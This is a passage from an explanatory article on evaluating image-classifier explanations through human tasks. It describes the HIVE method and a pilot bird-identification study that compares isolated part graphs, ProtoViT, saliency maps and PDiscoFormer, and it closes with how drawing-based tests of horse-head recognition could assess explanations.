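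An explanation can pass such a test and still not help a reader. HIVE, a method that Sunnie Kim, Nicole Meister and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests explanations by having people use them to complete tasks. Tomczyk and colleagues followed its protocol in a pilot study in which 33 people used explanations to choose a bird's true species from four candidates and to predict the model's answer.

| Explanation | True species chosen | Model's answer predicted |
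|---|---|---|
| Isolated part graph | 43.4% | 51.5% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 46.5% |
| Saliency map | 40.4% | 38.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 33.3% |

The study was small, and the researchers report a significant difference only between the isolated part graph and PDiscoFormer. Participants who saw the isolated part graph were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, which could help people spot errors. But they failed to predict the model's answer almost half the time, even though its explanations had done very well in the removal test.

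Ben-Yosef and colleagues' experiments with altered drawings are close to a removal test for named contours and relations, but they measured human recognition, so they show whether people need a relation. To test the model's explanation, one would compare the importance the explanation gives a relation with how much the model's own score falls on the same drawings. A HIVE-style test would show people the marked parts and the list of relations, and ask whether the program had accepted the picture as a horse's head.
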